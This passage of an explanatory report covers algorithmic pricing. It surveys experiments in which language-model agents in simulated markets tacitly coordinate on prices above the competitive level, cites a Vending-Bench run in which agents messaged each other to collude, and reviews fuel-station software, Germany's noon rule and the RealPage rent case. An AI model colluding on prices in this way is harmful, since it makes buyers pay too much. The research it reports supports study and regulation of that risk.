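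Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found a similar overshoot when they put GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, into the two-seller market. Two agents told to value future profits reached a price of 2.31, 57% above the competitive price and well above the monopoly price. According to the demand formula, 64% of buyers go without at that price, and each seller earns 0.239, hardly more than the competitive profit of 0.223.

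This check on high prices almost disappears when buyers cannot go without the good. If going without is worth −1 to them instead of 0, a price of 2.31 loses only 3% of buyers, and each seller earns 0.636, about two and a half times the competitive profit. The agents might have chosen other prices in such a market. But an agent that set its price too high might see its profit rise, whereas the same mistake with an ordinary good would soon reduce its profit.

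### Unequal patience, data and size

Real sellers differ from each other more than the paired agents in these experiments do, and Keppo and colleagues tested which differences matter. Their main experiments used an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.) They ran each condition ten times, with up to 1,000 periods per run. Each agent's instructions included a discount factor.

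Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at 1.80, or 22% above the competitive price, after an average of 195 periods. Two agents with a factor of zero settled at 1.47. An explicit number therefore had an effect where the vague phrase about preferring earlier profit had not, although the models also differed. When one agent had a factor of 0.95 and the other had a factor of zero, the price was 1.62, or 10% above the competitive level. This fits the theory that the patience condition must hold for both sellers, because a seller that cares only about current profit has no reason to pass up a profitable price cut. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the patient agent stayed at about 1.65 and the impatient one priced just below it.

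Unequal data had a slightly larger effect. One agent saw its rival's past prices and the other did not, and the price fell to 1.58, or 7% above competitive. Keppo and colleagues extend the patience condition to cover this case. If ρ is the probability that the rival detects a cut, keeping the price up is worthwhile when

d ≥ (D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ(C − N)]

where D, C and N are again the profits from undercutting, colluding and competing. For the two milk shops, certain detection gives the familiar threshold of 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5. If the rival noticed only one cut in four, the threshold would be 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. In the experiment, the agent without rival prices simply held at 1.60, and the better-informed agent tried higher prices, got no response, and moved to 1.55. Sellers who post their prices in public, as filling stations do, would seldom have such unequal information about each other.

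Pairing models of different sizes had almost no effect on the price. When the researchers paired the 32-billion-parameter agent with a 14-billion-parameter one, the two settled at 1.78, still 21% above the competitive price, though they took 458 periods to get there. The patience condition does not depend on model size. Both agents had a discount factor of 0.95 and could see each other's prices, so neither had a new reason to undercut or a better chance of going unnoticed. The larger agent also changed its price less often, 48 times in the first 344 periods of one run against 83 for the smaller, which gave the smaller agent a steady price to copy. However, both models came from the same family, so the experiment did not test models from different makers.

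Repeating the experiment with GPT-5-mini gave less reassuring results. Unequal patience and unequal data again lowered prices, from 57% above the competitive level to 36% and 42% respectively, but buyers would still have paid far too much. These figures are rough because each condition had only five runs. The model also priced too low in one case, when two agents with a discount factor of zero charged 1.05, barely above cost, although a higher price would have earned more even in a single period.

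### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient agents. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. They measured all three prices against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but additional sellers lower the competitive price, so each market needs its own benchmark. The pricing rules for the logit model give the following figures.

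| Sellers | Price the agents reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Excess over the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Three agents reached exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, although they might have picked it only because it is a round number. Five agents did not settle within 1,000 periods. Their figure is the average of the lowest price on offer in the last period, so it probably understates what a typical buyer would have paid. More competitors helped, but buyers facing five sellers paid 15% too much instead of 3%. Many people have fewer than five pharmacies or filling stations within easy reach.

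### Mixing models from different companies

Competing sellers will often buy their agents from different companies. Lee compared markets in which all four sellers used the same model with markets that mixed two models or all four. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods, using a shortened version of the first ending from Fish and colleagues. The table shows the markets without OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, the market where all four sellers used it, and the market where each seller used a different model. Extra profit is 0% at the competitive level and 100% at the monopoly level.

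| The four sellers' models | Extra profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| All Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| All DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| All GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The figure for GPT is negative because the sellers' prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away, not because the sellers competed. Customers would have been better off with a cartel charging the monopoly price.

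Across all combinations, mixed markets averaged 31% of the extra profit and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models were used mattered more than whether they were mixed. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50. Prices fell over the first 30 periods, and then these two models mostly stopped adjusting, so markets that started higher tended to finish higher. Two GPT agents were enough to keep most markets from settling. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it. Lee warns that no single two-model result remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons he made. There is stronger evidence that the market with one of each model was more competitive.

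Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage sellers to use different algorithms. Lee's results show that this might help or backfire, depending on which models sellers choose. A combination that works now might fail after the next update, since companies replace their models every few months.

In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini agents kept prices high, charging 1.85 on average compared with 1.79 for the DeepSeek agents, but the DeepSeek agents earned considerably more. Lee points out that an authority looking for the seller that raised the price would find one of those that gained least.

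The fixed opening prices also matter because they could spare sellers the difficulty of finding a common high price without talking. Two shops that bought the same cheap Gemini model would both open at 3.00, even if neither knew what the other had bought. The shops might also be using the same instructions. Fish and colleagues note that OpenAI's store for customised chatbots, announced in January 2024, already offered several that help users set prices.

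### What the agent can see

A seller also decides how to connect the agent to the market, and Bichler and colleagues found that this choice can move prices from near the monopoly level to near the competitive level, even when the model stays the same. They compared two arrangements of Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In the first, the agent used a raw list of both sellers' past prices to set its price every period. In the second, it used a summary of its own results to assign probabilities to possible prices every 25 or 50 periods.

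The main market works like the milk example, with fixed demand up to a ceiling price. Buyers kept 15% of the total gain from trade (the ceiling price minus the cost of supply) when both sellers used the first arrangement, and 95% when both used the second.

To find the cause, the researchers returned to the logit market and changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each change. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the raw list with a summary, roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. Doing both reduced the excess further, and the complete second arrangement, with updates every 50 periods, reduced it to 13% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The information the agent received therefore mattered much more than the form of its answer. An agent with the raw list can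 notice that its rival's cuts follow its own, while an agent with the summary can learn only that a high price sold badly. Consistent with this, 96% to 99% of the agents' notes discussed the rival when the agent had the raw list and could see rival prices, compared with 3% to 6% when it had neither.

However, hiding rival prices from one seller's agent did not reliably restore competition. In one run, an agent with the raw list faced an agent that saw only summaries of its own results. The first kept returning to high prices, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. The market price averaged 0.26, compared with a cost of 0.10 and a ceiling of 0.36. When the second agent could also see its rival's prices, the average rose to almost exactly the ceiling. Markets of three and four raw-list agents also gave odd results. Three agents repeatedly raised and undercut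 prices, while four held the ceiling price from period 74 onwards. Each of these mixed or larger markets was run only once, so the results show that these outcomes can happen but not how often they do.

### Competing with ordinary pricing software

Sellers will adopt language-model agents only if the agents are profitable against the software that rivals already use. Bichler and colleagues tested every pairing of seven standard learning programs in the fixed-demand market, and 25 of the 28 pairings ended near the competitive price after ten million periods. Over 2,000 periods, the summary-based language-model agent earned 71% to 72% of total profit against each of four standard programs, mainly by undercutting these slow learners while they were still experimenting. Buyers kept 72% to 84% of the gain from trade, so the first sellers to adopt language-model agents might well bring prices down.

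The advantage depended on the rival's information. One learning program, like Asker's, also calculated what its other prices would have earned. It kept pricing a step or two below a raw-list agent and took 71% of total profit over 300 periods. By the end, prices had fallen most of the way to the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues likewise found that a language-model agent and a trained Q-learner never settled on a common price. The two agents' prices ended 2% above the competitive level when the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above it when the Q-learner kept learning.

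A very simple rival produced the worst result for buyers. Bichler and colleagues paired a raw-list agent with a rule that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step after no sale. From the third period, the agent matched the rule's price exactly. Equal prices split the customers, so the rule made a sale and raised its price, and the agent followed. Both reached the ceiling in period 21 and stayed there. This was a single run, and many commercial repricers undercut the cheapest rival instead. Still, the language-model agent reached the monopoly price alongside a rule that does not learn, in what would be three weeks of daily pricing.

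### Agents that can talk or divide a market

In all these experiments the agents could respond only to prices and sales. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which the company Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 4.6 on its Vending-Bench test. Agents in that experiment had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. This is much closer to explicit than to tacit collusion, because the messages leave a record that an investigator can read. A seller can prevent it by blocking its agent's messages to competitors, but an agent that watches posted prices needs no messages to collude.

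Agents can also avoid competition without matching prices. In work by Lin and colleagues (2024), which Lee summarises, two agents each decided how much to sell of two products, and each had lower costs for one of them. Without communicating, each withdrew from the product that its rival could make more cheaply. Some of this is efficient, since the cheaper producer makes each product, but it leaves buyers of each product with a single seller. An authority that looked only for matching prices would miss this behaviour. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) later used the same kind of market and found broadly similar levels of collusion whether the paired models came from the same company or from different ones. Fish and colleagues found that agents also reached collusive outcomes in repeated auctions, where bidders gain by keeping their bids low.

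### From simulated markets to real ones

Sellers can reach high prices by accident more easily with these agents than with earlier learning software. Lee's all-Claude markets settled within 10 to 15 periods. A seller can set up an agent with a few sentences that any manager might write, without a programmer or a simulated market for training. Because a handful of companies supply the models, rivals may also end up using the same one.

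The simulated markets are simpler than real ones in ways that could push prices in either direction. Unit costs never change, so when a rival's price drops, the agent does not have to work out whether the rival is undercutting or paying less for its supplies. Fuel retailers face that problem whenever wholesale prices move, and it should make coordination harder. No new seller can enter, no seller runs out of stock, and each agent prices a single product. Fish and colleagues added small random changes in demand and still found high prices, but they did not vary costs. Most of the experiments also used small or inexpensive models. That may be realistic for a grocer with thousands of products, since every new price requires a query, but it leaves unclear how the strongest models would behave.

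There is little evidence of sellers using language models to set prices. According to Keppo and colleagues, Delta has announced that generative AI determines part of its domestic ticket prices, and Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small real shop in an experiment called Project Vend. Fish and colleagues report that Virgin Atlantic has also adopted such tools. None of these sellers is a landlord, a fuel retailer, a supermarket or a pharmacy, but this is weak reassurance because firms have reasons not to disclose their use of these tools. Fish and colleagues quote a prominent law firm that advises clients to disclose nothing publicly about their pricing algorithms, since a court might treat the disclosure as communication with competitors.

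Fish and colleagues cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Language models could not do this work for most of that period, so the figures mainly concern older software. It is also unclear why markups grew faster at these firms. AI may have helped them keep prices up or cut their costs, or firms whose markups were already rising may have been more willing to pay for it.

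For now, some suppliers leave the final decision to a human operator. Bichler and colleagues cite one such blueprint, which Anthropic released in September 2026 for agents that connect to a merchant's catalogue, stock and pricing systems. An operator would catch absurd prices, such as those of an agent stuck at 3.00 while its sales collapse. The operator would be less likely to stop the pairs that settled near 1.80, because seeing a rival also charge 1.80 gives no obvious reason to refuse.

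## Fuel: station price records and limits on price changes

Filling stations were using pricing software years before language models could set prices, and their prices are better recorded than those of landlords, grocers or pharmacies. The record is especially good in Germany, where every station has had to report price changes almost immediately to the Federal Cartel Office's market transparency unit for fuels since 2013. Comparison apps show these prices to drivers.

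Petrol is much the same at every station, so quality explains little of the difference in price between two stations. Researchers can also see roughly what the fuel cost, because traders quote a daily wholesale price for the ports of Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp. Suppose petrol sells for €2.10 a litre when the wholesale price is 85 cents. Value-added tax takes 33.5 cents, and energy tax, carbon tax and a stockholding fee take another 79.9. That leaves about 96.5 cents, so the margin is about 11.5 cents, which still has to cover transport, staff and the site. A researcher would need the wholesale cost of thousands of products to do the same for a supermarket.

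Six companies make 84% of retail fuel sales in Germany, according to *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German research institutes ZEW and DICE. Prices jump, then fall as stations undercut each other in small steps, until margins are thin and a station raises its price again. Economists call this an Edgeworth cycle. Stations went through about one cycle a day in 2013 and seven or eight a day by early 2026.

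### Finding the stations that used software

Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but there was no public list of the stations that had bought it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had to infer adoption from the prices, reasoning that a station's pricing would change suddenly once software began setting it. In the 2020 working paper that preceded the article, they measured how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded when a nearby rival changed its price. For each station and each measure, they searched for the date that best divided the series in two, and tested whether the difference between the two periods was too large to be due to chance. Economists call such a date a structural break. They counted a station as an adopter if it had breaks in several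 measures close together. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software came on the market, as one would expect if the method was detecting software.

Simply comparing adopters with other stations would still mislead. A manager might buy the software because a new rival nearby was squeezing margins, and the comparison would then understate its effect on margins. If the manager bought it because business was good, the comparison would overstate the effect. The researchers therefore used the decisions of brand headquarters as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a station adopts but has no other connection with its margin. If most of a brand's other stations show breaks, headquarters has probably bought or promoted the software, and this station is more likely to get it whatever its local conditions. The estimate uses only the part of adoption that headquarters' behaviour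 predicts.

The researchers found that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted.

This pattern is more informative than the average effect. Software can raise a seller's profit in ordinary ways, such as by predicting demand better or detecting when commuters are in a hurry. If that explained the higher margins, a station with no competitor would gain at least as much as any other, and so would the only adopter in a market of two, but neither gained. The comparison also requires only data on how margins changed and where, so it avoids the difficulty of estimating the competitive price, which affects most field evidence on collusion.

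The size of the effect is less certain than its pattern. The abstract of the published article contains no percentages. The widely quoted figures come from the working paper, which reported that margins rose 9% on average and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted algorithmic pricing. Its headline result covered only two-station markets. On the 11.5-cent margin in the example above, a 28% rise would be 3.2 cents a litre.

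### What the breaks might be instead

This evidence is weak in one respect, because the researchers never observed the software. A break might instead come from a new manager, a faster feed of rivals' prices, or a decision at headquarters to take pricing away from local staff. If such errors are random, they usually make the estimated effect too small, but they may not be random. One sign of adoption was a quicker response to rivals, so "both stations adopted" could partly mean "both stations began to follow each other closely", which might raise margins whether software or a person sets the prices.

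Headquarters' decisions are also an imperfect instrument, because a brand that buys pricing software may change its strategy at the same time, for instance by telling its stations to stop matching every discount in the neighbourhood. The result for stations without competitors rules out some alternative explanations, such as a better supply contract, which would have raised margins everywhere. It does not rule out a decision to compete less hard, because that would not affect a station with no competitors. But that explanation fits poorly with the results from markets where only one station adopted, unless a brand's restraint is profitable only when its neighbour also holds back. That would itself be tacit collusion, arranged by people at headquarters.

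In the working paper, margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the programs had gradually learned to coordinate. A station that changes its price 20 times a day makes about 7,300 changes in a year, far fewer than the simple programs of Calvano and colleagues needed. So if software did learn to keep prices up, it was more capable than those programs, or its supplier had trained it beforehand. Station managers may also have spent the year adjusting the settings.

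Purchase records would resolve much of this uncertainty. They would show whether the two stations in a market had bought their software from the same supplier, which matters a great deal for the law and can't be determined from price data. Much of the case against fuel-pricing software currently rests on this one study. It provides good evidence that margins rose when neighbouring stations all changed how they priced, but weaker evidence that learning software was the cause.

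### Coordination without software in Perth

People can raise fuel margins together without autonomous pricing agents. *Learning to Coordinate*, a 2019 paper by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, describes how, based on 15 years of station prices in Perth, the capital of Western Australia.

Perth has a rule that should prevent fast software from coordinating prices. Each station must tell the state government by early afternoon what it will charge the next day. That price takes effect at 6 a.m. and stays fixed for 24 hours. The government publishes all the prices on a website called FuelWatch, where both drivers and oil companies can compare tomorrow's prices with today's.

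From about 2010, BP, the market leader, experimented with raising its prices on a particular day of the week and waiting to see who would follow. Over roughly three years, the large retailers all came to raise their prices sharply every Thursday and cut them by 2 cents a litre on the days after. Each company then knew what price to expect from the others. Competition softened and margins rose. Byrne and de Roos attributed the change to price leadership and experiments by the dominant firms, with no learning algorithm involved.

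A retailer that broke the pattern could have undercut its competitors for a whole day before any of them could respond. That was evidently not tempting enough, as the patience condition predicts. The retailers took three years to agree on a pattern without discussing it. Software might shorten that stage, and the German evidence is consistent with this. A ban on pricing agents would remove whatever the software adds, but it would not prevent the sort of coordination that Perth's retailers worked out for themselves.

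### Germany's noon rule

Germany has since tried a remedy that applies whether a person or software sets the price. The Kraftstoffpreisanpassungsgesetz (fuel price adjustment act), in force since 1 April 2026, allows a station to raise its prices only once a day, at noon, but to cut them at any time. The same limit applies to companies that dictate prices to stations, and violations can lead to fines of up to €100,000.

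The Iran war, which began on 28 February and drove up the price of oil, prompted the law. According to a committee report of the Deutscher Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, the reasons for the law were that some pump prices had risen much more than the price of crude oil and that the Cartel Office considered the frequent price changes a problem. The idea predated the war. An earlier paper from the Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg, the office of that state's premier, pointed to the growing number of daily price changes and to Austria, which has the same noon limit.

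The rule quickly made price changes less frequent. The Bundesregierung's *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026), the federal government's answer to questions from members of parliament, reports an average of 20 to 22 price changes a day before the rule and 6 to 7 afterwards. The law restricted only increases, but cuts also became less frequent. Assuming each of the seven or eight daily price cycles before the rule began with a single increase, stations made 12 to 15 cuts a day then and make five or six now.

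Most stations complied. In the first month, fewer than 3% of price changes broke the rule, and well over 90% of those fell between 11:30 and 12:30, which the government attributed at least partly to technical problems. Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) still reports thousands of breaches, some of them serious. Both can be true, because 15,000 stations that each sell three fuels can make up to 45,000 price increases at noon every day. The authorities can detect a breach from the reported prices alone, without examining anyone's software.

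### Margins in the first two weeks

To test whether drivers paid less, Jung and colleagues used prices from about 15,000 stations between 18 March and 15 April 2026 to calculate each station's daily margin over the wholesale price, averaged across three days. They compared each station with itself, fitting a line to its margins before the rule and testing for a jump on 1 April. They adjusted for the day of the week, public holidays and school holidays.

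| | Petrol | Diesel |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated jump in margin, cents a litre | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.2 to 8.3 | −2.6 to 7.3 |
| Daily margins before the rule, compared with 31 March | within about 2 cents | from 15 cents lower to 5 cents higher |

Margins exclude tax, so a driver would also pay value-added tax on the increase, bringing it to nearly 7 cents a litre at the pump, or about €3.40 on a 50-litre tank. Simpler versions of the calculation gave 5.9 and 6.4 cents for petrol. The estimated effect on diesel was not significant, but diesel margins may still have risen, because the interval in the table includes a rise as large as the one for petrol. Diesel margins had been swinging too widely for two weeks of data to reveal an effect of that size.

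The petrol estimate depends on the assumption that margins would have continued along their earlier path without the rule. The rule took effect at every German station on the same day, so the study had no unaffected stations for comparison, and the market was already one month into an oil shock. Wholesale prices were also missing for four of the first six days under the rule, because traders quote none at weekends or on public holidays, and Good Friday fell on 3 April and Easter Monday on 6 April. For those days, Jung and colleagues had to estimate the wholesale price from crude oil or carry the last quotation forward. The measured effect peaked at about 8 cents in that first week but then settled slightly below 6 cents, so the missing quotations cannot account for all of it.

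According to the government, the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April, fell, peaked again on 8 April and then dropped to roughly its late-March level. For petrol, however, the gap between wholesale and crude oil prices rose in early April and stayed up. Jung and colleagues measured margins against the international price at the North Sea ports, so their figure would include anything that German refiners and wholesalers added. If the government used German wholesale prices instead, the two accounts could be reconciled, and filling stations may have kept little of the extra money after the first week. The large oil companies own both refineries and stations and can take their profit at either end, so it is hard to tell from such figures who benefited.

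### How a limit on increases could raise prices

Two effects of the rule could explain why margins rose even though it was meant to help drivers. First, it makes price cuts riskier. Before April, a station that cut its price and gained nothing could undo the cut within the hour, but now it must wait until the next noon. This fits the fall in the number of cuts. Second, a station has to choose a noon price that will still cover its costs the following morning. When wholesale prices may jump overnight, the cautious choice is to set a high price and lower it later. Claus Ruhe Madsen, the transport minister of Schleswig-Holstein, told the press that stations were doing this. If he is right, the effect should be largest in an oil crisis and shrink when prices are steady.

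The third possibility is that the German limit makes it easier for stations to coordinate. Before the law, a station that wanted to end a round of undercutting had to raise its price first and lose customers until the others followed. Now all stations can raise prices at the same moment, so none has to go first. The law also still allows software to match a rival's price cut within minutes at any hour, whereas a limit on cuts would have given a station that undercut its rivals some time to profit from it.

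The limit could still help drivers, because a pattern with one price peak a day is much easier to learn than one with eight, and stations have more reason to compete during the cheap hours if they know customers are waiting for them. Petrol is now cheapest between about 7 a.m. and noon and most expensive between noon and 4 p.m. Jung and colleagues found that the effect on petrol margins was about 5 cents lower at 7 a.m. and about 4 cents higher at noon than at midnight. Their data contain prices but not litres sold. If many drivers moved their purchases to the morning, the average price they paid rose by less than the average posted price.

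Ramona Pop, who heads the federation of German consumer organisations, pointed out that refuelling in the late morning, when prices are lowest, suits few people with jobs. By September the difference between the day's highest and lowest diesel prices had reached 17 cents a litre, according to the motoring club ADAC, more than before the rule. That is €8.50 on a 50-litre tank. The rule favours people who are free in the morning over those who have to refuel in the afternoon, a division that doesn't closely match the one between rich and poor.

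Smaller brands raised their petrol margins by about 0.8 cents a litre more than large ones. Jung and colleagues suggest that large chains held back because regulators watch them and because they know their prices move the market. The regional results are harder to use because the paper's introduction describes the effect as weaker or absent in eastern Germany, while its estimates show petrol margins rising 0.7 to 0.9 cents more there than in the west.

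### From April to December

No later study has settled the matter, and other policy changes have made it harder to study. The package of laws that introduced the noon rule also strengthened the Cartel Office's powers against excessive prices from 1 April, which may have restrained the companies just as the rule took effect. A two-month cut in fuel tax, worth about 17 cents a litre, began on 1 May. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Hohe Spritpreise* (2026) reported that a further three-month cut was due at the start of October. Each of these measures can change the relation between pump prices and costs independently of the noon rule. The Cartel Office's July review, *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), found that companies had passed on most of the first tax cut and that prices fluctuated clearly less under the noon rule. Fewer fluctuations help drivers who dislike searching for a good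 price, but they don't show that prices were lower.

Opinion has nevertheless turned against the rule. Express' *Wirkt preistreibend* (2026) reports an August survey by the association of independent filling stations in which about two thirds of respondents wanted the rule abolished. This is hard to reconcile with the April study, in which small and independent brands had apparently gained the most. The gain may have faded after the first weeks, or higher margins may not have made up for lost sales and the trouble of complying. Justus Haucap, who co-wrote the study, said in September that some stations had changed their opening hours because night-time margins had shrunk.

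The ADAC also called for the rule to be abolished, and Schleswig-Holstein took the demand to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, in late September. On 4 December, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Forderungen nach Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026) reported that most participants in a discussion at the economics ministry wanted the same. The law requires the ministry to evaluate the rule after one year, so an official assessment is due in spring 2027, but it will cover few weeks unaffected by the tax cuts or the war.

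### Longer experience in Austria and Western Australia

Since 2011, Austria has allowed fuel stations to raise prices only at noon, so stations and drivers have had time to get used to the rule. The rules in the three places differ in ways that matter for competition.

| | Germany | Austria | Western Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increases | Once a day, at noon | Once a day, at noon | Once a day, at 6 a.m. |
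| Cuts | At any time | At any time | Once a day, at 6 a.m. |
| Prices the public can see | All stations | The cheaper half of stations | All stations, a day ahead |

Austria's price comparison shows only the cheaper half of stations, which gives a station a reason to cut its price so that drivers will find it there. Germany copied the Austrian limit on price increases without this feature. Even with it, the two empirical studies cited by Jung and colleagues show no clear effect on average prices in Austria. In one of them, Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert compared Austria with a "synthetic" Austria, a weighted mixture of other places chosen to resemble it before the rule. The first German study lacked this kind of comparison. In theoretical work, Martin Obradovits concluded in 2014 that the Austrian rule might leave consumers worse off, and Philipp Denter, writing in the month the German rule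 began, found that such a rule may raise average prices somewhat.

Western Australia's rule has run since 2001. In 2007 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission estimated that Perth's margins, relative to those in other Australian cities, had been about 1.9 cents a litre lower under the rule than before it. Critics disputed the method. Even if the estimate was right, it covered the years before BP began its experiments, and a regulator who stopped measuring in 2007 would have missed the more important development. Companies need time to adapt to a new rule, and what they learn may cancel its early benefits. Similarly, the rise in German margins in April may have been a fortnight's caution that later wore off, and 28 days of data are too few to show whether the change lasted.

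### Limiting speed or limiting information

Alexander MacKay and Samuel Weinstein proposed a more general remedy in a 2022 law review article, *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*. They argued that pricing algorithms can raise prices without explicit or tacit collusion when one seller can reprice faster than another. Competition law does not cover this harm, so they proposed direct regulation, including limits on how often algorithms may change prices and bans on using rivals' prices.

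An example makes the mechanism clearer. Suppose two stations sell nearly identical fuel and, to keep the numbers simple, have no costs. Each sells

10 − 5 × its own price + 4 × its rival's price

If the two stations choose prices at the same time, each station's most profitable price is 1.67 when the other also charges 1.67, so that is the competitive price. Suppose instead that one station sets its price each morning, while the other has software that responds at once. The fast station's most profitable price is 1 + 0.4 × the slow station's price. The slow station's manager knows this, so she puts it into the formula and finds that her sales will be 14 − 3.4 × her own price. Her most profitable price is therefore 2.06, and the software responds by charging 1.82.

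Both prices are above the competitive level, by 24% and 9%, and both stations earn more than before. Neither has threatened the other. The slow station's manager has noticed that cutting her price will win her few customers, because the software will then cut the fast station's price too. If she raises her price, the software will also raise the fast station's, though by less. The effect is strong here because drivers switch readily between the stations. If they cared more about the brand, the fast station's price would depend less on the slow one's.

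Requiring both stations to set prices simultaneously, once a day, would bring the prices in this example back to 1.67. Western Australia's rule does that, but under Germany's a station with fast software can still respond to every cut. Germany's experience is therefore a poor test of the proposal, and people who cite the April figures against any limit on repricing are claiming too much. Perth is a fairer test. Daily pricing there removed the advantage of speed, but the companies still competed with each other every day, could see every price, and learned to coordinate by other means. Limiting how often prices change can address the harm that MacKay and Weinstein described without preventing the older problem of coordination between companies.

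The alternative is to let stations change prices as often as they like but forbid their software to use rivals' prices. Hiding rivals' prices helped in the simulated markets of Bichler and colleagues, but it would be harder in real fuel markets. Stations display their prices on signs, and Germany requires them to publish every change for drivers, so anyone who wanted to break the rule could still get rivals' prices within seconds. A breach would also be harder to detect from reported prices than a forbidden increase at three in the afternoon, so an inspector would have to examine the software or its data feeds.

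A partial ban might also do harm. After an Australian competition case over a service that supplied petrol retailers with each other's prices, one large retailer lost access to the data while its rivals kept it. Byrne, de Roos and three colleagues found that price competition then weakened. The retailer without the data could no longer react quickly, much like the slow station in the example. A ban on using rivals' prices would have to cover all the stations in a market, including those where a manager reads the sign across the road and types in the price by hand.

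## Rental housing: rent data, economic models and the RealPage record

Rents are harder to observe than gasoline prices, which filling stations post by the road. A landlord usually sees only the rents that rivals advertise, while discounts, renewal rents and upcoming vacancies stay private unless landlords share them. Many large American landlords have shared this information with RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents.

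Most of what outsiders know about the software comes from the amended complaint in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), in which the federal government and ten states quote internal documents and testimony. The government chose the quotations, and no court has ruled on what they prove. ProPublica reported that RealPage settled the federal case in November 2025 on terms that restrict its use of competitors' data, but admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty. In September 2026 the Department of Justice filed a proposed judgment against Pinnacle, one of the landlords it had sued.

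### From private leases to daily recommendations

RealPage has sold three pricing products. YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), share much of their code. Lease Rent Options (LRO) belonged to a competitor until RealPage bought it in December 2017.

Landlords who used YieldStar or AIRM sent RealPage new data every night: the rent on each signed lease after discounts, the length of the lease, renewals, and rental applications. RealPage added data from landlords who used its other products, so the combined data covered more than 16 million flats, although the two programs priced only about 3 million.

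RealPage trained AIRM's models on pooled data three or four times a year. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), one model predicted whether a prospective tenant would apply for a flat, and two others predicted whether a current tenant would renew. Every night the software forecast vacancies and applications for each floor plan (a group of similar flats in one building). It also used private leases from similar buildings nearby to estimate how many tenants a change in rent would gain or lose. The next morning, the manager saw a recommended rent for each floor plan.

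Once the manager had entered a rent, the software calculated prices for individual flats and lease lengths. If too many leases were due to end in the same month, for example, it raised the price of a new lease ending then. A common setting included rivals' expiring leases in this calculation, so rivals' data could affect the final price even when the manager had rejected the recommendation.

LRO depended on landlords to type in competitors' rents each week, often from public websites. In a 2018 training document, RealPage told LRO clients that it could not fill in those rents for them because that might count as "price collusion". The government points out that YieldStar and AIRM did much the same thing automatically.

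### Limits on cuts and automatic acceptance

The government alleges that YieldStar and AIRM had built-in limits that favoured rent increases. Suppose similar flats nearby rent for $1,500 to $1,900, and a building with many empty flats would need to charge $1,450 to fill them. The software would not recommend less than $1,500, the bottom of the local range. It would instead lower its target number of leases and calculate the rent that earned the most from that smaller number. If the building had already reached its target, the software would recommend $1,900, even if some flats were still empty. Another rule, called the governor, kept the recommendation at the recent average rent when the model's best price for the day would have brought in less revenue than the day before.

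The lower limit matters more as more landlords use the software. If every building in a group of rivals followed the recommendations, none would charge less than the group's lowest rent, and this minimum could therefore rise much more easily than fall.

Managers could accept many recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time, with a written business reason. A RealPage adviser reviewed the rejections and could take a disagreement to the manager's superior. The software could also accept its own recommendations, within default limits of a 3% change in a day or 8% in a week. A landlord who left this on had something close to an autonomous pricing agent. RealPage's internal training material described persuading clients to widen the limits over time.

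RealPage doesn't deny that it pooled private data. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that the pooled rents were typically lower than advertised rents and that using them had lowered rents. The company also says that landlords were free to reject recommendations, that the software could recommend decreases, and that it never advised anyone to keep vacant flats off the market. This last claim is compatible with the government's account, but setting a higher rent with the aim of signing fewer leases also leaves flats empty.

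RealPage and the government give similar figures for how often landlords followed the recommendations. RealPage put acceptance for new leases at under 50%, according to Multifamily Dive. The government reports 40% to 50% for January 2017 to June 2023, counting a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. The District of Columbia's attorney general claimed more than 90%. According to Bisnow's *RealPage, Landlords Say DOJ Trying To Improperly Expand Antitrust Law*, RealPage and several landlords complained that the Justice Department had dropped the words "up to" from a figure of up to 80–90%.

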